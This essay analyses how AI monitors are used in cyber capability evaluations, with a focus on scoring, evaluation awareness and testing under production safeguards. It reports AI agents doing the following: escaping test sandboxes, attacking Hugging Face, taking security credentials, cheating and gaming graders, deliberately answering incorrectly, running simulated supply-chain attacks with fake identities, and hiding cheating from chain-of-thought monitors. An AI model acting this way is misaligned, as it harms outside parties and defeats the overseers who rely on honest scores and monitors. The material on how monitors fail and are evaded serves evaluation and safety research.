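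Long runs make the problem worse. These calculations count false alarms per run, but a live monitor may check the same run many times. If it makes 100 checks, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, about 10% of good runs will trigger at least one false alarm. Keeping the rate per run at 1% would require no more than about one false alarm per 10,000 checks. Repeated checks also give the monitor more chances to catch a bad run, so per-check and per-run figures shouldn't be compared.

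### From one transcript to thousands

Some people doubt that a monitor able to recognise misconduct in one transcript can do so reliably across thousands. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, helped investigate the July attack and had to rely on AI models to read most of the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes his complaint that the models' analysis was "often missing key details, wrong" and overconfident. Fortune argues that this calls into question OpenAI's plan to use AI models as monitors.

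The objection has some force, but Greenblatt's team was trying to work out why hundreds of agents acted as they did, who coordinated them and in what order events took place, which is harder than raising an alarm. METR's automated classifier was especially bad at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories in its analysis. But a monitor could confuse the two and still correctly raise an alert.

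Triage can also reduce the number of alerts that reach people. Suppose the 547 alerts in the example go to an investigating model that dismisses 95% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the true ones. Staff then receive about 68 alerts, of which 43 are true. But the investigating model also dismisses about five bad runs that the first monitor caught.

This arithmetic assumes that the two models make different mistakes. If both accept an agent's claim that its target is simulated, the second check adds little. Greenblatt's criticism also applies more strongly to the investigator than to the first monitor, because the investigator must reconstruct events from long transcripts. OpenAI's investigating agent can run code to examine evidence, and the later comparison with network logs should catch some errors caused by relying on the evaluated agent's account.

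In a triage system, the reviewing model can't catch a case that the first stage doesn't send it. If OpenAI's activation probes caught 90% of bad activity, the random 5% sample of what they clear would raise the share reaching the reviewer to only 90.5%. The sample is mainly meant to show over time what the probes miss, since OpenAI is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. NDTV Profit reports that frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. A developer could do the same for cyber evaluations, but it would cost more.

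In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked outside targets much less often when the instructions stated that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. The same list would give a monitor a rule to apply, instead of leaving it to guess what the testers intended. A person would still have to act on the monitor's alerts. OpenAI staff traced the June 27 alert to the evaluation and let the run continue.

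Software can check some rules without interpreting the model's reasoning. If an evaluation is supposed to be sealed, any successful connection to the live internet is a violation, whatever the agent believes about it. Checking for such connections would have exposed Anthropic's misconfigured environments and OpenAI's July escape, if the check covered every machine the agents could reach. It wouldn't have helped AISI, which allowed internet access. A monitor there would have had to distinguish downloading a tool from sending malicious code to a stranger, which requires access to the agent's actions and a clear statement of what the agent may do online.

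## Does monitoring distort the result of an evaluation or improve it?

A monitor can correctly judge which actions are in scope and still distort an evaluation's result. It may stop runs that would have succeeded, or change the behaviour of a model that knows about it. If its verdicts influence training, later models may learn to write less openly. The extent of these problems depends mostly on how the developer connects the monitor. The developer also has to weigh them against the scoring errors that are common when nobody reads the transcripts.

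### Runs that a monitor stops

In an invented example, a developer makes 200 runs of a cyber evaluation with a monitor that ends any run in which the model leaves the test's scope. The model solves the task in 60 runs and fails in 120. In the other 20, the monitor stops the model before it solves the task. The score depends on how the developer counts those 20 runs.

| Treatment of the 20 halted runs | Calculation | Score |
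|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 ÷ 200 | 30% |
| Drop them | 60 ÷ 180 | 33% |
| Count them as successes | 80 ÷ 200 | 40% |

The true figure lies between 30% and 40%. Dropping the halted runs is only right if they would have succeeded about as often as the rest, and there is little reason to expect that. At OpenAI, agents tended to leave the scope when they were stuck on tasks that no model had solved. If that holds here, most of the 20 halted runs would have failed, and the true figure is close to 30%. But if the monitor mistakes unusual, legitimate exploits for violations, it is stopping some of the model's best attempts, and the true figure is higher.

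The tester can narrow the range by reading the 20 transcripts. Suppose four were false alarms, and the model solves three of those tasks when the tester repeats them. If the other 16 runs count as failures because the model did break the rules, the score becomes 63 out of 200, or 31.5%. Often the tester won't need to do this extra work. If the developer requires stronger safeguards at 25%, or at 45%, all three treatments lead to the same decision. At 35%, the decision depends on the treatment, so the tester should publish all three figures.

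Testers already face a similar counting problem in alignment tests. Petri, a tool in which one AI model acts out a scenario for another, can rewind a conversation when the tested model refuses or suspects a test, so a single scenario may produce several versions of the conversation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a behaviour occurs in the last version, in any version, and on average across versions.

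A monitor could also block one forbidden action and let the run continue, so the model could still complete the task legitimately. But a block is evidence to the model that its actions are being checked, and a persistent model may try to get around the check. The classifier that Anthropic built for its own evaluations after the July incidents blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This sacrifices the run's result for containment, which seems right when the next action might reach a real company.

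### METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice can matter far more than in the invented example. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

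METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a success as cheating if the model achieved it by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't meant to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

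| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. A time horizon depends heavily on results from the longest tasks, and METR had no data left for several of those tasks after it excluded the cheating attempts.

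METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

Monitoring didn't cause this problem. If METR hadn't looked for cheating, it would have had only the estimate of more than 270 hours and no reason to doubt it. But METR's result depends on how well it detects cheating, because the usual estimate is too high if it misses a cheat and too low if it mistakes a legitimate success for one. METR could calculate all three figures because the runs had finished. If a monitor stops a run early, nobody knows whether the model would have succeeded.

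Some cheating is also evidence of dangerous ability. Breaking out of a sandbox may be useful to an attacker, but extracting an answer from a badly protected test is of little use outside the test. A tester can count both as failures at the assigned task and still report the breakout separately as evidence of the model's abilities.

### Models that think they are being watched

People often behave better when they know someone is watching, and a model might too. In a capability evaluation, the greater worry is that a model would deliberately score below its real ability.

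The direct evidence that a warning about monitoring changes models' behaviour is fairly weak. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models mention hints in their prompts when they write out their reasoning. Models mentioned the hints in 20.7% of trials normally and in 21.8% when told that their reasoning was being observed, a difference that chance could easily explain. A rough calculation from the number of trials puts the true effect between a fall of 1.5 percentage points and a rise of 3.7. The experiment also measured how openly models reported an influence, not how hard they tried, so we can't infer from it how a warning would affect a cyber score.

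OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it only in lower case. No frontier model followed them more than 15.4% of the time, and telling models about a monitor raised the rate only slightly. These results are less reassuring for GPT-6 Astra, which has far more control over its reasoning and sometimes alters it when told about monitoring.

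Models also reason about observers that nobody has mentioned. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. They define *metagaming* as reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the task's scenario, whether or not that reasoning is correct.

Researchers followed OpenAI's o3 model through part of its training, before it had received any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero in capability tests, but the model's broader reasoning about graders and oversight became more common in those tests too. In some environments, it became more common even though the model's reasoning did not get longer.

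In one example, a model was instructed not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that observers would see that it had, and decided to obey. If the calculation had been part of a capability test, the model's belief about observers could have changed its score.

The study also shows when a model might hold back. In one environment, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain level would prevent its deployment. As training progressed, the model reasoned more about being in an evaluation in this version, but not in a version where scoring *below* that level would prevent deployment. In the first version, the share of misaligned answers had risen from 1.7% to 10.8% by the time OpenAI released o3. A high score in a real cyber evaluation can delay a release or lead to new restrictions, so testers have good reason to leave those consequences out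 of the prompt.

A model can recognise a test without any sign of a monitor. Souly and colleagues put Claude models in simulated scenarios where they could sabotage safety research. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, it mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, while an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. But when the researchers ran ordinary coding tasks in the same simulated environment, the models couldn't reliably tell the results from real use. This suggests that the kind of task caused much of the models' suspicion that they were being tested. A capture-the-flag exercise looks like a test with or without a monitor, so switching off the monitor won't do much to disguise it.

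#### The grader that OpenAI's agents imagined

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being watched. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the July agents' efforts to fool a grader that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. METR describes how they called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen a flag that agents had computed instead of captured, because they thought the grader would find where the flag first appeared in that agent's transcript. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag.

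If the agents had believed that nobody was reading, many would probably have submitted the flags and stopped. The scores would have been false, but the attack might not have happened. The agents imagined a grader, which deterred them from one way of cheating, but they then looked for others. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of coding agents on impossible tasks, tests the effect of a single sentence telling the agent that its work will be watched, and measures whether cheating moves to a channel described as unwatched.

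The episode is a weak argument against monitoring, since the agents acted on this belief when no such check existed. They also imagined someone who would lower their score, and they might have responded differently to someone who would stop the run.

### Monitors that the model isn't told about

If nobody tells the model about a passive monitor, the score should be the same as with the monitor off, apart from chance.

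This holds only if the model can't detect the monitor in some other way. The monitor must not slow down the model's commands or leave files and processes where the model can find them, so it should run on separate machines that the model can't reach. That isn't easy to ensure, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security sensors.

An unannounced monitor leaves the model's existing expectations unchanged. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) argues that telling a model it is unwatched differs from telling it nothing about an observer, because the model can doubt the claim that it is unwatched. If it is told nothing, it has no concept of an observer in its context, so neither belief that someone is watching nor doubt about it can affect its behaviour.

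The distinction is useful, but the second half of the argument is hard to reconcile with how recent models behave. The metagaming study found models reasoning about oversight that nobody had described to them. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model it was training, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from training tasks that did mention a reviewer. Anthropic returned to a version of the model from before it learned the habit, discarding three days of training.

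So models can carry the idea of an observer from training into a test with no mention of one. They would do the same with the monitor off, so this is no reason to leave it off. It does give evaluators a reason not to tell a model that nobody is watching, because the model may not believe them. The claim would also be false if a monitor were running.

A developer can test whether announcing a monitor affects the score by running the same tasks with and without the announcement. The test needs many runs, because even with 200 in each group and scores around 30%, a difference of less than about nine percentage points could be due to chance.

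### When a monitor's verdicts reach training

The best-supported worry about chain-of-thought monitors is about training, where a developer can penalise a model for triggering an alert. Baker and colleagues tried this in 2025 with the coding agent that could cheat by editing its tests. To earn the reward, the agent had to pass the tests without its reasoning triggering the monitor.

At first, the penalised agent cheated less and produced more genuine solutions than an agent trained without the penalty. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor eventually caught almost none of it. In one example, the agent wrote some sensible ideas for fixing the code and then changed a test to make it pass.

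An agent that writes about its cheating loses its reward under this scheme, but one that cheats without writing about it is rewarded like an honest agent. Training therefore favours hidden cheating as well as honest work. The monitor in this experiment read only the reasoning, and one that also read the actions would have caught such simple cheats. But Baker and colleagues expect models to get better at complex cheating without readable reasoning, and developers often have no independent measure of cheating to show when a model has started hiding it.

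#### Accidental grading

Developers have since applied this kind of pressure by mistake. OpenAI found that, while it was training several recent models, some of the AI graders that helped set the reward could see the models' chains of thought. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of training attempts. OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably hadn't made the models much harder to monitor, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

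OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research and added information in response to its questions. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. His remaining concern is about effects too small for OpenAI's tests to detect. For example, if a model mentioned a desire for power in one in every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the model might learn to stop mentioning it while its monitorability score stayed the same.

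The reviewer puts the chance that the models learned to leave out something of this sort at perhaps 3%. But a weak pressure can add up over a very large amount of training, and OpenAI treats the amount as a commercial secret, so outsiders can't rule it out. Even if the models did learn this, their reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The problem is therefore less serious for a monitor in a cyber evaluation, which looks for actions outside the scope, than for researchers trying to learn a model's goals.

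Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the reward system, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error exposed a smaller number of chains of thought near the end of Opus 4.6's training. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and, among other repairs, added protections against such exposure.

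These leaks matter for testing because a model brings what it learned in training to every later evaluation, so even a well-designed monitor may have less informative reasoning to read. Redwood Research's reviewer thinks that training on the outputs of earlier models, or training a model's final answers in ways that also change its reasoning, may do more harm than these small accidents.

#### Why tests largely escape this

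An ordinary capability evaluation avoids this pressure because the model isn't learning from it. The pressure returns if the developer later trains the model on the transcripts or keeps adjusting it until the monitor stops flagging it.

In training, the pressure to evade a monitor is hard to remove completely. Anthropic modified its training-time classifier to avoid rewarding evasion. One way to do that would be to discard the stopped attempts instead of giving them a low reward. This would reduce the pressure but not eliminate it, because the training data would still include hidden cheating that earned rewards, but no open cheating. Baker and colleagues warn of a similar effect when developers fix only the faults that a monitor flags, though they had found no evidence of it.

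METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. It also gave OpenAI credit for not training against the chain of thought. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, which it couldn't check without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Scores that nobody has checked

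Reviews of transcripts suggest that scores can be inaccurate even when no monitor interferes, contrary to what we have assumed so far. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes cases in which scores were too high because agents had found the answers or exploited the grading, and others in which scores were too low because something had stopped a capable agent from succeeding.

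Cheating badly affects cyber evaluations. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built an AI tool to search its old transcripts. The tool found models looking up published solutions to capture-the-flag challenges online, and people confirmed the successful cases. Every model that Britain's AISI tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) found a gap between the share of Cybench tasks that models passed and the share they had genuinely solved. It also points out that Anthropic removed cheated attempts from Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but didn't apply the same check to its cyber scores.

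An inflated cyber score may make a developer more cautious, but it also makes models hard to compare. If a new model cheats less than its predecessor, its raw score may fall even though its ability has improved.

Scores can also be too low. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed agents' records on three benchmarks and found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, but a failing score doesn't show whether it did. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. In their own case study of an airline customer-service benchmark, faulty and ambiguous tasks had cut one measure of agents' reliability nearly in half.

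Impossible tasks lower a score in the same way. If the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model has solved are all impossible, a model that solves 350 tasks scores 39% on the full set but 50% on the 700 that can be solved. When an agent explains why its task can't be done, the tester knows to check that task.

Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect from a score, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. In a test cited by Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high score would be penalised and that it "should intentionally answer incorrectly". Without seeing that reasoning, a tester would have taken the result as evidence that the model lacked the ability.

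Reading the chain of thought doesn't catch all cheating. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models called the action wrong less than half the time. A check on a score therefore has to cover the models' actions too. According to CyberScoop, AISI can currently detect cheating with a mix of manual review and AI monitoring, but it warns that this may not always be true.

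The reviewer's mistakes matter more for correcting a score than for finding dangerous behaviour. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a model sometimes attacks real systems, and a person can easily throw out the false alarms. But a corrected score is accurate only if the reviewer rarely misses cheating and rarely flags honest work. People should therefore check a sample of the unflagged runs as well as the flagged ones.

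Most of this checking can wait until the runs have finished, so it is a stronger reason to read transcripts afterward than to read them live. Live monitoring helps most when one fault can affect many runs. Baker and colleagues monitored a frontier model during training, and their monitor flagged the test-skipping trick before the researchers noticed it, which helped them fix the environment before the trick spread further.

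OpenAI's July evaluation had a fault of this kind. A score treats each run as a separate attempt by one agent, but about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages. Some agents with the same task formed teams, and a few worked together on the intended solution. A correct and apparently honest answer might have come from several agents, which a reviewer reading one transcript at a time could miss. OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, when the main message board had been running for about two days, and many of them joined it. If someone had noticed the board on July 8, OpenAI could have closed it before starting those runs.

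## Should a model be tested under the safeguards it will have in deployment?

People who say that a test should match deployment may be making a claim about measurement or one about safety. The measurement claim is that a result describes the product only if the developer tests the production configuration, meaning the model with the system prompt, harness, classifiers and monitors that customers receive. The safety claim is that a test environment should have at least as much protection as a deployed system. OpenAI made a version of the measurement claim on July 20, 2026, when it wrote that a useful evaluation should reflect the kind and length of work a model does in deployment. Ten days later, Anthropic made the safety claim, writing that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

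### Realistic tests and safe tests

A test that copies the product exactly can still be dangerous. If a developer gives a coding agent, set up as customers receive it, a hacking exercise on a machine with an open internet connection, the test measures the product, but only the product's own safeguards protect outside systems, and they may not be enough. Anthropic checked what the safeguards in its products would have done in its three main incidents. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions by the coding agent, would have stopped two. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have stopped all three, but a tester who wants to measure hacking ability has to turn those off.

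A test can also be well contained when the model's configuration is very different from the product's. AISI's Zero Energy range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. But the range had no internet access, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services that they should have had to break into first. This made the task easier, but the models still couldn't reach a real company because the range was offline.

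The safety claim is therefore about the level of protection, so the tester doesn't need to copy the product's safeguards. A tester can make up for a missing classifier with stronger isolation and closer monitoring. A cyber evaluation may well need more protection than the product, because testers prompt the model to attack something and the model may be unfinished.

Monitoring is one safeguard that both claims now support. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that when outside customers use Astra, the company monitors all of the model's tool use for misaligned behaviour, with a system based on the one it uses internally. An Astra evaluation without such a monitor would be less like the product and less safe.

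### What each measurement needs

Whether a test should use the production configuration depends on what the tester wants to estimate.

| Quantity | Set-up it needs | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest ability | Blocking classifiers off, refusals reduced, the best available harness, a long reasoning budget | How often the model would use the ability unasked |
| Tendency to leave scope | The prompt and harness of interest, simulated outside targets, and nothing that stops the model before it acts | Whether a safeguard would have stopped it |
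| Strength of the safeguards | Production safeguards on, with skilled people or models trying to get around them, and the same requests with safeguards off | What an attacker could do with a stolen copy of the model |
| Risk of the whole product | The full production configuration, on tasks that resemble real use, followed by a limited release | Very rare events, and later changes to the product or its users |

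A passive monitor can run in all four set-ups.

In its own tests of Astra, OpenAI varies which safeguards are active. It tests the model on difficult conversations without system-level safeguards, to check that the model behaves well enough on its own. For users under 18, it tests with the teenage protections in place. Its jailbreak tests, in which attackers write prompts meant to get past the model's safety training, leave out the production classifiers, so, as OpenAI points out, they measure only one layer of its defences.

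To estimate the strength of a safeguard, the tester also has to decide how many attempts an attacker gets. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed. This is a demanding standard, because even if a defence stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

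The argument for testing without safeguards is also stronger for some risks than for others. OpenAI distinguishes two ways in which a model like Astra could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. The argument is stronger for misuse, because malicious users will try to remove the safeguards. Ordinary customers have no such aim, so it makes sense to start with the configuration they have when estimating how often Astra would take unauthorised actions while working for them. The distinction between the two risks is imperfect, because a model might get around the safeguards on its own. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

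### OpenAI's hundredfold drop

The best evidence that configuration matters comes from an evaluation OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach. It measures how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this rate can drop more than 100-fold with a production harness and system prompt.

OpenAI's texts differ on which product it used. The blog post and one passage of the technical report name the ChatGPT harness and system prompt. Another passage of the report names the Codex harness and system prompt and gives the result as less than 1% of the baseline. This equals a fall of more than 100-fold, so OpenAI may have described one experiment in two ways or found similar effects with both products.

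The finding is preliminary, and nobody outside OpenAI has reproduced it. The phrase "can drop" may describe the best case rather than the average. OpenAI also gives the ratio but not the starting rate. If models with the plain research prompt attacked infrastructure in half of their runs, a hundredfold drop would still leave attacks in one of every 200 runs, or about 250 in an evaluation with 50,000 runs. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and passed them to the other agents.

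We also don't know which part of the change caused the difference. Codex's prompt tells the model to stay within bounds, but the harness, which determines which tools the model has and how it uses them, changed at the same time. It would help most to know how many ExploitGym tasks the models solved with each set-up. If they solved as many with the production prompt, evaluators could tell models to stay within bounds in every capability test without lowering scores. If they solved far fewer, the prompt would be preventing some solutions, as a blocking classifier does.

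Even a precise result for Codex wouldn't apply to every product built on the same model. Businesses that buy access through OpenAI's API can write their own system prompts and use their own harnesses, and a behaviour that becomes 100 times rarer with one prompt might become common again with another.

### Replaying the incident with action review

OpenAI also replayed recorded runs from the incident to test Codex's auto-review mode, a part of its production configuration that intervenes when a model misbehaves. The mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run.

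This is also a preliminary result that OpenAI reported about its own product, and OpenAI hasn't published how many runs it tested. A run can contain many dangerous actions, so blocking "most" of them could still miss the one that does the damage. But blocking an action early in a run might prevent all the later ones.

A recording can't show how an agent would respond to a block, because the agents in it have already acted. A persistent model might stop, ask for help or look for another way. OpenAI's long-running model looked for another way when a scanner blocked its login token.

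OpenAI used a better method for that model. It rebuilt a few situations from internal use in which the model had misbehaved, and ran the model again with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed action, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a shared machine, but the command timed out before it ran. An outside reviewer might have judged the severity differently, since the model could not have predicted that the command would fail.

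Rerunning the model is an imperfect test of a safeguard because the model doesn't always repeat its misconduct, and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the original environments perfectly. If a safeguard records no violation in one rerun, the model may not have misbehaved that time. The tester therefore needs many reruns, both with the safeguards on and with them off.

### Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks

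In September 2026, AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra that recreated parts of the summer's incidents in a simulation. AISI ran the tests before the model's public release, with the cyber classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

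The attacks resembled the one that Mythos 5 had attempted against real programmers in July. Punto Informatico's Italian report *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes the steps. AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. The model then proposed attacking a target outside the test, found a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. It used several invented identities to submit harmless contributions and post supportive comments, until the simulated reviewer trusted it and accepted the malicious code.

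AISI used the summary of failed attempts to start the model at a point where the permitted routes had already failed, which is when agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had also gone out of bounds. This is a sensible way to study a rare behaviour, but it makes the 29.2% a rate for models already stuck on a hacking task. It isn't the rate for hacking tasks in general, and it is even further from the rate for ordinary customers.

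Stricter instructions about scope reduced the attacks, as they had at OpenAI, but Astra still occasionally completed one on the simulated internet.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a real product, a person might have refused, so the tester has to decide how to simulate users' answers. A run with an automatic "no" would have been a useful comparison.

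#### What the figure shows about the released product

AISI's result shows that Astra can carry out a deceptive attack over many steps without being asked, and that it did so more often than its predecessors in the same simulation. Both findings matter to anyone deciding how much to rely on the released model's safeguards.

The result doesn't measure how often the released product would do this, which also depends on how often customers' agents get into such a situation and how often the safeguards fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in 10,000 puts Astra in a position like the one AISI created, and the safeguards miss 5% of its attacks. The product would then complete about 1.5 attacks per million sessions (0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.05). If the safeguards missed half, it would complete about 15 per million, but AISI's result would still be 29.2%.

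Even this calculation is too simple, because a production system prompt would probably also change the 29.2%. The safeguards might also be worst at catching the attacks that the model plans most carefully. For example, a supportive comment from a fake account looks harmless without information about who wrote it and why.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have noticed signs that the environment wasn't real and behaved differently. This could have raised the rate, since a model may attack more freely if it thinks its victims are simulated, or lowered it, since a model may hold back if it suspects its conduct is being tested. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that Astra might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

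OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post from a company that sells protection against such attacks, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI had also been training its newer models to respect limits in light of the July incident, so Astra may do especially well on tests that resemble that incident. In a note added to the system card on September 9, OpenAI warned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Because the ranking changed between tests, neither percentage should be treated as a measure of a model's behaviour in general.

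### The case against matching

A developer that tested only its production configuration would be assuming that the configuration will hold. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Attackers can get past safeguards. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (methods that work across many requests) against the best-defended AI systems. A capability score measured with safeguards on could be out of date as soon as someone uses such a technique.

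Theft of the weights would remove the safeguards altogether, and OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra and restricts access to them because of that risk. Attackers may also be able to get similar capabilities without theft, by waiting for open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing a closed model with its safeguards off may therefore give an early view of what attackers will soon be able to do with an open one.

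Access to a model can also widen, with or without the developer's consent. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos to approved organisations, but unauthorised users reached it through an outside contractor. This entry in the OECD's incident monitor is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. But the reported incident illustrates why a developer shouldn't base its estimate of a model's ability on the users it intends to admit.

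Some models have no production configuration. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so there was no customer set-up to copy. The nearest equivalent would have been the tools and controls that the model's few internal users had. A model that OpenAI plans to sell may not have a final configuration when testing begins, since the test results help determine its safeguards.

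A released model may have several configurations. OpenAI has trained Astra with a setting that makes it refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk. Testing Astra with the ordinary setting wouldn't show how it responds to those users, and OpenAI can change either setting after release.

AISI designed its July tests to match a human attacker's conditions, including internet access. AISI acknowledged in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that such conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public". This was reasonable for measuring ability, but a test that gives a model an attacker's access needs to limit that access. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed some systems as out of scope but didn't specify how agents were allowed to use the open internet.

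These objections are strong against testing only the production configuration, but they don't show that a bare model is the worst case for every risk. A customer may connect an agent to email, company files and working passwords, none of which exist in a sealed test. The product may therefore have more ways to do harm than the bare model, even with its safeguards on, and a developer that tested only the bare model could miss them.

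### Paired tests

Evaluators can test a model both ways by running the same tasks with production safeguards off and on, and monitoring both sets of runs. The difference in results shows what the safeguards do. AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 covered both cyber ability and safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A paired test goes further by using the same tasks for both.

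A simple pair has a problem when the task is hacking. A good cyber classifier will stop most runs near the start, as Anthropic's would have done in its incidents. The model then has little chance to leave the scope, and the tester learns about the classifier but not about the model's restraint. Adding a set-up with the production prompt and harness but no classifiers helps to separate the two. Here are invented results for 500 runs of each set-up:

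| Set-up | Runs that solved the task | Runs that left the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Research prompt and harness, classifiers off | 200 | 50 |
| Production prompt and harness, classifiers off | 190 | 2 |
| Full production configuration | 5 | 0 |

The research set-up gives the best estimate of ability, 40%. The production prompt and harness cut the share of runs that went out of scope from 10% to 0.4% and only slightly reduced the number of solutions. The classifiers then removed about 97% of the remaining solutions. So few runs lasted long enough to test the model's restraint that the zero in the last row isn't evidence that it has become more restrained.

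A claim like OpenAI's needs many runs. Two violations in the example's 500 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%, so the drop from 10% could be as small as 7-fold or as large as 200-fold. A developer that wants to claim a hundredfold drop has to run many more attempts or start from a very high rate.

To learn how restrained the full product is, a tester needs tasks that the classifiers allow, such as a long office or coding task with a missing file. OpenAI's agents first probed the package server in May while working on a spreadsheet, not while hacking. A tester could give the product and the bare model the same impossible spreadsheet task and record how often each gives up, asks for help or looks for a way around the network controls.

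Runs with the production safeguards and runs without them need the same passive monitor. If only the protected runs had one, and the models could detect it, the tester couldn't tell its effect from that of the safeguards. The monitors that customers receive, including any that can pause a session, are part of what is being tested, so they belong in the protected runs. The passive monitor should operate separately from them and cover every run in full. Both sets of runs also need the same strong sandbox, since the production safeguards may fail and the tester is trying to find out how often they do.

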